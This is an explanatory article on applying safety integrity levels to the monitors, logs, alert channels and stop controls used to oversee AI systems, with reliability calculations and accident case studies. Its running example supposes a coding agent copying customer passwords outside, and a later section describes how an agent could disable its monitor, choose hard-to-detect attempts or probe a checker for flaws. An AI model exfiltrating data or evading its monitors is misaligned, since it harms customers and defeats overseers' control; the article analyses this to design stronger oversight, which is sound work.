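# Assurance Levels for the Monitoring and Logging Systems Behind Human Oversight of AI

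## What monitors and logs do for oversight, and what an assurance level is

Human oversight of AI means people watching an AI system, judging what it does, and being able to intervene. An AI model that writes software or answers customers all day produces far more than anyone can read, so overseers rarely see the system directly and depend on other tools. A monitor examines the model's inputs, outputs, actions or internal activity and flags what needs attention. A log is a stored, time-ordered record of events that a monitor or a person can use while the system runs and an investigator can use afterwards. Alert channels carry warnings to the people on duty, and stop controls let them halt the system.

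An assurance level is a grade that sets how much rigour and evidence engineers demand in building and checking a system. Older safety-critical fields already use these grades, and they could also apply to the monitors and logs that people rely on to catch an AI system's failures. It remains open how high the grades should be for AI oversight, and whether they should depend on what a monitor or log does for oversight or on what kind of component it is.

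### The oversight chain

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe human oversight as a control loop. Overseers monitor the AI system and its task, assess risks against the goals of oversight, decide, and intervene, then see the effects of the intervention as they continue monitoring. The loop works if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so an overseer with a good dashboard but no power to act achieves little.

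The equipment around the overseer turns this loop into an oversight chain, in which the equipment records an event, detects a problem and delivers an alert, a human decides what to do, and an intervention takes effect. Suppose a software company lets a coding agent, an AI model that runs commands on its own, fix bugs in the company's programs overnight. While trying to get a test to pass, the agent starts copying a file of customer passwords to an outside server.

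1. A logging program writes each of the agent's commands to a log store, with the time.
2. A monitor, itself a second AI model, reads every new entry and flags the copying as suspicious.
3. An alert channel sends the flag to the phone of the engineer on duty.
4. The engineer opens the log, reads the commands that led up to the copying, and judges whether this is a theft of data or a routine backup.
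5. The engineer uses the stop control, which ends the agent's processes and cancels its access keys.

The chain succeeds only if the copying stops, and a failure at any step can prevent that. The logging program may miss commands that the agent runs from inside another program. The monitor may rate the copying as harmless, or the alert may arrive an hour late. The engineer may mistake the alert for another false alarm, or the stop control may end the agent but leave a background copying process running. Any one of these failures lets the passwords leak, even if the other four steps work. Gaube and colleagues likewise say that monitoring gets worse when relevant cues are hidden, delayed or scattered across systems.

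Both the monitor and the engineer read the log in this live chain. A security team may read it the following week to learn what the agent took and whether it had tried before, and an auditor may read it months later. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into similar layers. Real-time overseers correct single outputs before harm occurs, systemic overseers look for patterns over many cases and change the system, and compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. In their air traffic control example, controllers get collision warnings as they work, while engineers later use unalterable logs and replay tools to trace why a prediction was wrong.

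Live monitoring and later investigation need different things from a log. A monitor needs entries within seconds and may not need last month's. An investigator can wait a day, but needs every entry, in the right order, with some assurance that nobody has altered them. A store that keeps only the last hour of entries would work well for monitoring but be of little use to an investigator. An archive that uploads once a night could support an investigation, but its entries would arrive too late for live monitoring.

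### Faults, and the levels that answer them

The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on workplace safety, divides failures of safety equipment into random hardware failures and systematic faults. Random failures come from wear and happen at unpredictable times, as when a disk in the log store dies. Systematic faults are mistakes in specification, design or use that cause a failure whenever certain circumstances occur. If the monitor's designers never considered file transfers made through a particular program, the monitor will miss every one of them. A spare disk protects against random disk failure, but a second copy of the same monitor would have the same systematic faults.

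Assurance levels exist largely because of design faults. According to IEC (2022), the International Electrotechnical Commission's overview of its own safety standard, designers in the 1970s concentrated on random hardware failures. As systems became more complex, they also had to address systematic failures, such as those caused by design faults. IEC cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems at chemical plants and on machinery. The primary cause was specification in 44% of incidents, changes after commissioning in 20%, design and implementation in 15%, operation and maintenance in 15%, and installation and commissioning in 6%. More than 60% of the failures were therefore built into the equipment before it entered service. These incidents are a thin basis for percentages about AI monitors, but it is at least as easy to imagine a specification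 omitting a hazard for a monitor as for industrial equipment.

IEC 61508 is a general safety standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems, and many industries have based their own standards on it. Its central idea is the safety function, a task that a person or piece of equipment must perform to prevent or limit harm. Each safety function has a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with SIL 4 the most demanding. The levels are based partly on the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function does not work when it is needed. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a university text, gives the following ranges.

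| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Upper limit in plain terms | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | fewer than 1 failure in 10 demands | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | fewer than 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
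| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The second column applies when demands come less than once a year on average, and the last column applies when they come more often. In the example, a command that the monitor reads counts as a demand only if it is a dangerous act by the agent, so which column applies depends on how often the agent acts dangerously. Lundteigen notes that some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic to build and operate, though many railway signalling functions meet it.

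Why have levels at all, when a probability would seem to settle the matter? Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Concepts and Requirements*, answer that the probabilities mainly cover hardware, which is not enough for a system made largely of software. Nobody can measure in advance the chance that a specification has left something out. A level therefore also fixes how much work the engineers must put into avoiding mistakes:

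- **Specification and documentation.** Engineers must document each step of development at every level, but Lundteigen shows the required effectiveness rising from low at SIL 1 and 2 to medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4. The same gradient applies to project management and to breaking requirements down into a clear hierarchy.
- **Testing and analysis.** Inspections, simulations and formal methods (mathematical statements of what the system must do and how it does it) carry no recommendation at SIL 1. From SIL 2 they belong to a set of recommended measures from which engineers pick at least one.
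- **Independent review.** The assessor must stand further from the project as the level rises. According to the table reproduced in Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, the minimum goes from an independent person to an independent department and then to an independent organisation.
- **Change control.** A modification sends engineers back to the appropriate earlier phase of the work, so a change to a SIL 3 function brings SIL 3 effort with it.

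Some duties are the same at every level. Lundteigen lists training staff, recording and analysing failures, and coordinating with cybersecurity analysis among those that apply from SIL 1 upwards.

The SIL scale does not handle security well. IEC's draft third edition of the standard requires the hazard and risk analysis to consider malicious action, but otherwise refers readers to separate security standards, chiefly the IEC 62443 series. That division makes sense for a pressure valve but is awkward for AI oversight, because the agent in the example may have enough access to edit the log of its own commands and because, as Gaube and colleagues warn, the oversight arrangements can themselves become targets of attack. A log store could meet a high SIL against faulty disks and careless programming and still be compromised by one well-chosen command. High assurance for a log therefore has to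 include a security grade.

Monitors that rely on machine learning raise a further difficulty, because they make errors of their own. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a car that should drive itself only on motorways in good weather. If the car uses machine learning to detect good weather, the detector's errors can threaten safety. The training data also serve as the detector's specification, and they never cover every possible input, so methods that check a product against a complete specification work less well. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 does cover some AI software. According to the draft's page at BSI, the British standards body, one class of AI software falls under IEC 61508 alone, and another must also meet extra requirements from a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

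A stated level can also mean three things. Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish the level that the risk analysis requires, the level that designers claim before installation, and the level that operating records show the function achieved. Buyers of monitoring software would do well to keep these apart.

### Grading the function, then its parts

IEC describes SIL as "a property of a safety function," so a component has no level apart from the safety function it serves. IEC (2004), a basic guide to the standard, gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. A hazard analysis establishes that when someone lifts the cover by 5 millimetres or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. A risk assessment then establishes how certain that must be, given how badly the blade could injure someone and how often people lift the cover.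 The result in this example is SIL 2, which applies to everything the function depends on, including the switch on the cover, the circuit, the motor and the brake.

The same method works for the coding agent. Its safety function might be to end the agent's access within two minutes of it starting to send customer data outside the company. If a risk assessment puts this function at SIL 2, the whole chain must fail in fewer than one in a hundred such cases. Each step must fail less often than that, because the steps' chances of failure add up. The engineer on duty counts as a step too, because IEC includes every part from the sensor through communications to the final actuator, along with any critical actions by a human operator.

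Passing the grade down in this way can give identical components different grades. A company that uses the same logging program only to bill customers for computing time would have no safety reason to grade it. Grading by kind of component would treat the two programs alike, and would be either too strict for the billing log or too lax for the safety log. (The EU AI Act's term "safety component" mixes the two approaches, since it covers components that perform a safety function and components whose failure endangers people or property.) Grading by function requires someone to carry out the analysis. According to Omron's *How Do The Requirements Of IEC 61508 Change*, the standard does not stipulate what level any particular application needs.

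The same log store can even have two grades, one for each use. It feeds the monitor during live operation, and if it stops, the agent can copy passwords unobserved, so the store inherits SIL 2 from the function it supports. When the security team uses the logs later, a missing hour might add several days of reconstruction without exposing anyone to new harm. An assessor could reasonably put that use below SIL 1, where IEC 61508 no longer applies. When one system serves both uses, IEC 61508 applies the highest level to the entire system unless the functions are sufficiently independent in their implementation. The company can build the whole store to SIL 2, or it can split off a small live feed for the monitor and keep an ordinary archive beside it. The split helps only if problems in the archive cannot affect the feed. If a full archive disk halts the program that writes to both, the archive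 still needs SIL 2.

Whether later use warrants a lower grade depends on the hazard, though. If the agent plants a weakness in the company's code that takes weeks to cause damage, investigators working from the archive may be the only people able to catch it in time. The archive is then itself part of a safety function. Specialists would not all agree. Lundteigen defines functional safety as the work of active systems that respond to hazardous situations, and excludes more indirect systems. IEC's examples of safety-related systems are broader and include safety-critical information systems, distributed monitoring systems, and decision-support tools whose errors affect safety. The broader list suits AI oversight better, because most oversight equipment works by informing a person.

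IEC 61508 is also limited to physical injury and damage to health, so it doesn't cover harms such as stolen passwords. IEC does allow engineers to use the standard's methods for other critical functions, such as protecting equipment from failures with serious economic consequences. For most AI oversight, the standard is therefore a model to borrow from and has less authority as a rule.

### Silent failure, common-cause failure and independence

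A silent failure produces no alert, so people mistake it for normal operation. If the monitor crashes at two in the morning, the engineer hears nothing, just as on a night when the agent behaves well. Safety engineers call such faults "dangerous undetected" and call the ones that the equipment reports "dangerous detected". Under a checklist for assessors in Lundteigen's text, a fault in a safety-critical input should either shut the system down or trigger an alarm that is itself safety-critical, with a written procedure for the operator who receives it. For the coding agent, the monitor could send a short signal every few seconds, and the agent would halt whenever the signals stopped. If the company prefers to keep the agent running and alert someone, the alert about the failed monitor needs as much care as the monitor itself.

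Such a signal proves only that the monitor is running. A monitor that can no longer detect data theft, perhaps after an update, will keep sending the signal. To find that fault, someone has to periodically simulate a theft harmlessly and check that an alert arrives.

A second monitor adds redundancy, meaning more than one element for the same function. Lundteigen and Rausand count redundancy as an important way to improve reliability, though it adds complexity. Its weakness is common-cause failure, in which one cause disables two or more safeguards that were supposed to be independent. If both monitors read the same log store, both lose their input when the store stops. Even with separate stores, two monitors built on the same AI model may miss the same problems, and both may depend on access keys that expire on the same day. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* counts a layer of protection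 as independent only if its designers can demonstrate that it has no potential for common-cause failure with any other layer they rely on.

According to Microchip's *Rationale*, documentation from a chip maker, two sufficiently independent elements can together claim a design-quality grade one step above what each holds alone, so two at the first level can support a SIL 2 function. Designers may use this step only once for any element, so they cannot reach SIL 4 by adding more low-grade monitors.

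Work on AI oversight has begun to address the first part of this discipline, listing what can go wrong. Gaube and colleagues offer designers a template for documenting an oversight arrangement. Under "oversight technology", they ask for its failure modes and give data latency as an example. They tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and reading head scans. The completed forms list delayed logging, data that nobody can trace across systems, lost signals, flat batteries, records left incomplete by synchronisation errors, and scans that never reach the AI server. The hiring form lists no failure modes for its warning tool and dashboard, which the instructions permit because users may skip any entry they find irrelevant.

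The template has no entry for how likely a failure is, how anyone would notice it, or what assurance level the tool should meet. In the insulin example, a flat battery could silence a low-glucose warning at night, and a synchronisation error could leave a gap in the data for a quarterly clinic visit. The template lists both simply as failure modes, though only the silenced warning could lead to a patient having a seizure while asleep.

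## What reliability theory says about how good a monitor must be

An oversight chain succeeds only if every step succeeds, so if the steps fail independently, its chance of success is the product of theirs. The following figures for the coding agent example are purely illustrative. Logging always works. The detector, the part of the monitor that decides what to flag, misses 10% of the agent's attempts to copy passwords. Alert delivery fails 5% of the time, the engineer overlooks or misjudges 10% of the alerts that arrive, and the stop control fails 1% of the time. The chain works with probability 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99, or about 0.76, so it fails on about 24% of attempts.

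Cutting the detector's misses to 1% would still leave the chain failing in about 16% of cases, and even a flawless detector would leave 15%. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a set of training slides from an industry group, also expresses safety integrity levels (SILs) as risk reduction, which is one divided by the probability of failure. SIL 1 begins at a tenfold reduction, but the original chain achieves only about fourfold, and the detector with 1% misses raises that to about sixfold.

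| Illustrative case | Detector misses | Alert fails | Engineer fails | Stop control fails | Chain fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 5% | 10% | 1% | 24% |
| Better detector only | 1% | 5% | 10% | 1% | 16% |
| Better alerts and engineer only | 10% | 1% | 2% | 1% | 14% |
| Moderate improvement in all three | 3% | 1% | 4% | 1% | 9% |

A detector that misses 10% also rules out SIL 1, however good the rest of the chain is. Only the last row of the table reaches SIL 1.

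Engineers often add the failure probabilities, which here gives 26%, slightly above the exact figure. In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand justify this shortcut for steps that fail rarely and independently. The sum is still an upper limit when one cause disables several steps at once, because overlapping failures can only reduce the overall failure probability.

Industrial systems can be just as lopsided. The 61508 Association analyzes an example shutdown system with three pressure sensors, redundant computer modules and two valve assemblies. The system fails on about 1.3 demands in 1,000, and the valves account for roughly four-fifths of that. The computer modules contribute less than 0.2%, so making them perfect would not noticeably lower the failure rate.

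### Failures that nobody notices

The 10% miss rate describes a monitor that is running. Assessing a monitor also requires the probability that it is down when the agent acts, which engineers calculate differently. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* distinguishes the chance that software fails on any one demand from average unavailability, which depends on testing and repair times and is meant mainly for hardware.

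Suppose a part fails silently at a constant rate of λ times a year, and someone tests it every τ years and immediately repairs any fault. The probability that it has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt while that number is small. It climbs in a nearly straight line from zero just after one test to λτ just before the next. Its average is therefore half the final value:

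average unavailability ≈ λτ / 2

A failure is about as likely to come early in the interval between checks as late, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval. A monitor that fails silently once a year would therefore be down about 4% of the time with monthly checks (1/12 ÷ 2), about 1% with weekly checks, and about 0.14% with daily checks. Including the detector's 10% misses, the monitor would fail on about 14% of attempts under monthly checks and just over 10% under daily ones. Daily checks of software take little effort, less than most other improvements to the chain.

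*Partial Proof Testing Example*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, restricts the formula to small probabilities and to demands that occur no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as the tests. The expected number of demands between tests should typically be far below one, because a test is meant to find a fault before a real demand occurs. If the agent tried to steal data every week, a monthly check would usually come too late.

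The test must also exercise the whole function. HSE gives the example of a shutdown valve that has 0.016 dangerous failures a year and is fully tested every four years, which makes it unavailable 3.2% of the time. Adding a partial test every three months, which finds a little over half of the failures, reduces this to 1.5%. Running the partial test every hour would reduce it only to 1.4%, because only the full test finds the remaining faults.

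The monitor's "still running" signal is a partial test of this kind. Suppose the monitor fails once a year on average. The signal reveals half of these failures immediately, and only a simulated theft, run every three months, reveals the rest. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.25 ÷ 2, so the monitor is useless about 6% of the time while its signal looks normal. More frequent signals would not change that figure, but running the simulated theft every week would cut it to about 0.5%.

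### Why a second monitor helps less than it seems

If two monitors each miss 10% of attempts and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 1% of attempts. But misses are seldom unrelated, so pairing monitors is not an easy way to reach a high assurance level. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that some demands are harder than others, so when one program fails, the demand is more likely to be a hard one and the second program is more likely to fail too. This happens even if the two development teams never communicate.

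Suppose nine attempts in ten are easy and each monitor misses 2% of them, while one in ten is hard and each monitor misses 82% of those. Each monitor then misses 10% of attempts overall. Both miss the same attempt 6.8% of the time, nearly seven times the 1% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates. In general, the probability that both monitors fail is the product of their separate failure probabilities plus the covariance of the difficulties, which measures how far the same attempts are hard for both. Designers seldom know this covariance and cannot easily estimate it.

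In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) describe a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which separately written programs were individually very reliable but failed together on many more tests than expected. Les Hatton later found that a majority vote among three such programs was still 5 to 9 times more reliable than a single program. A second monitor is therefore usually worth having, but nobody can assume in advance that it will improve reliability tenfold or hundredfold.

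Shared causes also account for most of the unavailability of redundant hardware. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a system with three identical components, two of which must work. Each component fails silently once in a million hours on average and is tested yearly. If one failure in ten has a cause common to all three, those failures produce about 87% of the system's unavailability.

### A complex channel beside a simple one

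Pairing two very different safeguards allows a stronger claim. Littlewood and Rushby's work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim plausibly that it has no faults, so its target was a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that engineers might claim it has no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect", where "perfect" means that its design would never cause a failure that matters for safety, however long the system runs.

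Let pA be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a given demand, and let pB be the probability that the simple channel B is not perfect.

1. The pair can fail only if A fails on this demand and B is imperfect, since a perfect B would have coped.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A fails.
3. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about B. It gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.
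4. The pair therefore fails with probability at most pA × pB.

The third step does not apply to two ordinary monitors, because a hard demand makes both more likely to fail, while a perfect channel never fails, however hard the demand.

The result needs a correction for common causes. Both channels might rest on the same misunderstanding of what the system has to do, so an assessor who sees A fail in testing may start to doubt B. Littlewood and Rushby put all such doubts into a single term, C, and assume that the pair always fails if a common fault exists. The bound becomes approximately C + pA × pB. With C at 1 in 100,000, pA at 1 in 1,000 and pB at 1 in 100, it comes to 2 in 100,000. Better channels would at most halve the bound, because C alone accounts for 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby cite British nuclear guidance that recommends claiming a probability no lower than 1 in 100,000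 for common-cause faults.

The paper then extends the result to a machine that runs continuously under a monitor. Dangerous failures that the monitor misses occur at a rate of at most M + F × pB, where F is the rate at which the machine does something dangerous, pB is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures in components they share, such as a sensor. If the coding agent did something dangerous once a month and its checker had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the second term would come to about one undetected act in 83 years. Failures in a log store that both depend on would count toward M, which a better checker would not reduce.

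### Putting the AI behind a checker

This arithmetic supports a design in which the complicated part has low assurance and a simple checker has high assurance. According to Littlewood and Rushby, aircraft guidelines suggest that a system can meet level A, the most demanding grade, with a main channel at level C and a monitor at level A. In the older Simplex architecture from control engineering, a simple, trusted controller takes over when a high-performance one approaches the limits of safe operation. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, favours a version in which a "doer" drives and a "checker" can overrule it.

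In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) apply the design to AI. They argue that high assurance requires a detailed understanding of how a component works, which nobody has for machine learning. They therefore put as little trust as possible in the AI and surround it with conventional guards. Their clearest example is an AI-controlled unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a specified block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can detect when the aircraft leaves, and an ordinary guidance system can bring it back. They note that F3269-17, an industry guideline for unmanned aircraft, endorses this approach.

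*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) describes the same guideline's run-time assurance, which replaces proof at the design stage with checks during operation. Under this approach, engineers who run an AI controller beside an older, trusted one must show that the monitor will detect when the system has left its defined bounds and hand over control before the system becomes unsafe. They must also show that the trusted controller can then keep the system safe, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make that controller fail.

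For the coding agent, the checker could be a network gate that blocks every transfer to an address outside a short approved list. The fallback is to suspend the agent, which is normally safe, like shutting down a reactor. The gate doesn't have to determine whether the agent is malicious or confused. It might need only a few hundred lines of code, which engineers could verify mathematically.

However, the gate has to act before the transfer. Winther and Fredriksen favour watching the state of the whole system and intervening as late as possible, which gives the AI the most freedom, but they have in mind physical processes that often change slowly. A password file can be sent out in under a second, and no fallback can undo that.

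A harder limit is that some dangers have no simple test. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a self-driving car, a conventional guard can check whether a planned manoeuvre is safe, but it needs the pedestrians' locations, which come from machine learning. If the AI fails to detect a pedestrian, a guard that relies on the same detections will approve the manoeuvre. Likewise, a network gate can check a destination address but cannot determine whether a harmless-looking code update to an approved site has passwords hidden in it. Detecting hidden passwords requires something closer to the learned monitor, which has the same uncertainty.

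A monitor also has to check the right property. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. Littlewood and Rushby argue that a monitor should have checked how the fuel was distributed between the tanks, which would have raised the alarm much earlier than a low-level warning. They recommend that designers take the checks from the safety argument for the whole system, because the specification of a single component may itself contain the error. For the agent, this means checking that no customer data leaves the company, rather than that the agent uses only approved commands.

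### The price of false alarms

Any safeguard that can stop something can also stop it needlessly. Littlewood and Rushby treat false alarms as a separate kind of failure with its own harms, and their most striking example is American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. A monitor on the aircraft treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, so a higher assurance level for its software would not have prevented the reset.

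Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor needs either a very strong claim that it will not raise false alarms, with perhaps a one in a million chance of imperfection, or a response that does little harm when the alarm is false. Suspending a coding agent for ten minutes usually does little harm, which is a good reason to let a simple checker do it automatically. The case is weaker if the agent is repairing a live payment system.

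When alarms go to a person, a more sensitive detector can make the whole chain less reliable, because the extra false alarms may lead the person to overlook more real ones. Suppose the agent issues 10,000 commands a night and the detector wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, so the engineer gets ten false alarms. The company makes the detector more sensitive, which cuts its misses from 10% to 1% but raises the false alarms to a hundred a night. If the engineer now overlooks 25% of real alerts instead of 10%, the chain fails in about 30% of cases, up from 24%. The 25% is an assumption, and only experiments with human overseers can measure the actual rate.

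Simple monitors have this problem too. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Monitoring of AI Models*, used plain rules about brightness and blur to detect photographs that a weld-inspection model could not handle. In an independent evaluation on 11,000 images, the rules caught at least 90% of the degraded ones, but Kaakai and Raffi acknowledge that there were still too many false alarms. One of their design principles is that monitoring should find every anomaly "while minimizing false alarms", but in practice these aims conflict.

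### How many tests a claim needs

If a monitor misses a fraction p of attempts, the probability that it catches every attempt in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p, testers need enough trials without a miss to bring that probability down to 5%. This takes about 3 ÷ p trials, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. At 99% confidence, it takes about 4.6 ÷ p trials.

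| Claimed failure probability | Level it just reaches | Failure-free trials, 95% confidence | Failure-free trials, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | SIL 1 | 29 | 44 |
| Below 1 in 100 | SIL 2 | 299 | 459 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | SIL 3 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | SIL 4 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The table that Daniels and Tudor reproduce from IEC 61508 is ten times stricter because it uses the demanding end of each level's range. It requires 300 trials for SIL 1 at 95% confidence.

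A single failure during testing can increase the number of failure-free demands a system must then handle. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied a reactor protection system that had to handle 4,603 simulated demands without a failure to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000. They calculated that if the software failed on the 1,000th demand and engineers repaired it, the repaired version would need to handle another 5,635 demands without a failure, more than in the original test. If the software failed on the first demand, the repaired version would need to handle 6,634.

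Such a test is hard for a learned detector to pass. A detector with a true miss rate of 5% belongs in the SIL 1 range, yet it would fail the easiest test in the table about three times in four. Testers can allow some misses if they run more trials, but more trials cannot qualify a detector with a 5% miss rate for SIL 2.

The numbers are also valid only if the trials resemble real use. Littlewood and Wright's reactor had a simulator that everyone accepted as representative, and a reliable way to judge each response. Nobody has a representative record of attempted data theft by AI agents, so testers have to invent the attempts. Daniels and Tudor add that the result applies only to the version tested, and that any change restarts the count unless engineers can justify keeping the earlier data. A company that updates its monitor every few weeks might therefore never finish a SIL 3 test.

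Their deeper objection is that software does not have a constant probability of failure. A program that mishandles 29 February can run for almost four years without an error and then fail on that date. Littlewood and Wright defend assuming a constant probability for their reactor, where demands are far apart and a restart probably clears the system's memory of earlier ones. Those conditions apply less well to a monitor that keeps its memory of an agent's session between commands.

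Failure-free testing can support longer predictions when there is other evidence that a system is sound. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a system that has run for n hours without failure has only about an even chance of surviving another n hours if nothing else is known about it. If engineers are already 95% confident that it contains no faults, the same n hours make another 10n failure-free hours likely. That confidence has to come from examining the design. This is feasible for a network gate but, in Bloomfield and Rushby's view, infeasible for a learned detector.

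### When the agent can affect its monitor

The formula for silent failure assumes that the monitor breaks down at moments unrelated to what the agent is doing. With daily checks, the monitor is down 0.14% of the time, so there is a 0.14% chance that it is down when a theft happens at a random moment. But an agent may be able to switch off the monitor before copying the passwords. If it does this in one attempt out of twenty, the chain fails in at least 5% of attempts, however often anyone tests the monitor.

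An agent can make a monitor's average miss rate misleading without tampering with the monitor. In the earlier example, each monitor missed 10% of attempts on average but 82% of the hard ones. An agent that had learned which attempts get through would make only hard ones, raising the miss rate to 82% with one monitor and 67% with two. Daniels and Tudor make a similar point about malicious features hidden in software, which may stay dormant for years until triggered and so may not be predictable by statistical methods.

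The two-channel result loses much of its strength for the same reason. Its third step is that a flaw in B gives no information about whether A will fail. That is false if A is an agent that probes B for flaws and misbehaves once it finds one. The only protection left is then the chance that B has no flaw. In Littlewood and Rushby's numerical example, this raises the bound from 2 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. The agent could also exploit the same flaw repeatedly.

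Even so, the reduced bound favours simple checkers, because a perfect gate has no weak spot for an agent to find, while a detector with a low average miss rate may have many. All of this holds only if the agent cannot alter the gate, so the gate must run on a machine the agent cannot reach, under credentials it does not have. If the gate blocks all traffic whenever it stops working, the agent also has no reason to crash it. One of Kaakai and Raffi's principles is that a monitor should share no dangerous failure mode with the AI it watches. For a capable agent, those failure modes have to include deliberate interference.

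### Learned detectors and high levels

With present methods, the learned detector at the center of an AI monitoring system can't achieve high assurance. It has no complete specification to check it against, and it misses too often for high assurance to be demonstrated statistically. But the log writer, the alert channel, the stop control and the network gate are conventional software, and engineers have built software of this kind to high assurance levels for decades.

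If the alert channel and the stop control each failed only once in 1,000 times, the illustrative chain would still fail in 19% of cases, because the detector and the engineer would be as fallible as before. A simple safeguard that needs neither of them helps more. If the network gate covers 80% of the ways the agent might send data out, and fails on 1% of those, theft succeeds in about 5% of cases with the same detector and engineer. It succeeds in less than 6% even if the gate fails only when the rest of the chain does. Both figures are within the SIL 1 range.

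Almost all of the remaining 5% comes from routes the gate does not cover, and an agent that chose only those routes would face the old 24%. The company would gain more by closing routes, for example by removing the agent's general internet access, than by raising the gate from SIL 2 to SIL 3. The learned detector is still useful on the routes that must stay open. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar arrangement in nuclear plants, where an intermediate system handles most deviations so that the disruptive and expensive emergency shutdown is rarely needed.

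The average figures also understate the harm that a failure in one of the simple links can do. A detector that misses 10% of attempts may well catch the next one, but a failed alert channel loses every alert until someone repairs it. If a company sends alerts from 500 agents through one channel, it loses the alerts from all of them when that channel fails. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that designers may need to treat logging as critical too. If the log is incomplete, the company may never learn its detector's miss rate.

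## What accident investigations show about failed alarms, displays and records

Reliability formulas need failure rates, which nobody has measured for most alarms and logs. Accident investigations provide a different kind of evidence by reconstructing, sometimes minute by minute, what the equipment did and what the people relying on it believed. They often also show how important people thought the equipment was before the accident. The four cases below involve a reactor, a power grid, a petrol depot and an airliner.

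### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure and then stuck open. Cooling water drained through it for more than two hours. The operators believed the valve had closed, because its light on the control panel had gone out. They also took other readings to mean that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted.

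According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported in October 1979, the plant had added the light after the same valve stuck open a year before the accident. But the light showed only the signal sent to the valve. On the morning of the accident, the signal to close was sent, but the valve stayed open.

American licensing rules set strict quality requirements for components classed as "safety-related". They did not class the valve this way because a second valve could block the same pipe, and they excluded the second valve because the first stood in front of it. Grading each component separately left out the function that mattered, which was showing the operators whether cooling water was escaping.

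More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The President's Commission found that the engineering firm Burns and Roe had recognised this danger during the design, but that nobody resolved it. Several instruments went off scale, and some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The alarm printer fell more than an hour behind events, so the operators could not use it to follow the accident live, and its record was incomplete because it jammed at one point and lost information.

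The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later required plants to show in the control room whether such valves are actually open or closed. It also sorted the instruments that operators need during an accident into graded categories.

### The North American blackout, 2003

On 14 August 2003 a power failure that began in Ohio spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, cutting off about 50 million people. Nearly two hours before it spread, the alarm system at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy had stopped working without alerting operators. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report, *August 14th Blackout*, gives a detailed chronology. A trade-press account, ENR's *Unreliability continues to haunt the grid*, adds when the control room recognised the failure.

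| Time | Event | Effect in FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives, and shortly afterwards the alarm and logging software fails | Nobody notices |
| 14:27 | A major transmission line disconnects and reconnects | No alarm and no log entry |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility phones about that line | The operators have no record of the event |
| 14:41 | The main server running the alarms fails, and a backup takes over | A computer engineer gets an automatic page |
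| 14:54 | The backup fails | The engineer gets another page |
| 15:05 | The first of several major lines fails after touching a tree | The operators do not know |
| 15:41 | The control room lights flicker | The operators realise that the alarms have failed |
| 15:46 | Cutting off customers around Cleveland and Akron may already be too late to help | The operators have begun to see the danger |
| 16:06 | Another line fails, and the blackout spreads out of control | |

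The alarm software had stalled while processing a single alarm. For almost an hour and a half, the operators took the lack of alarms to mean the grid was in good order. When neighbouring utilities, the regional coordinator and FirstEnergy's field staff phoned with contrary information, the operators discounted it based on their outdated picture of the grid.

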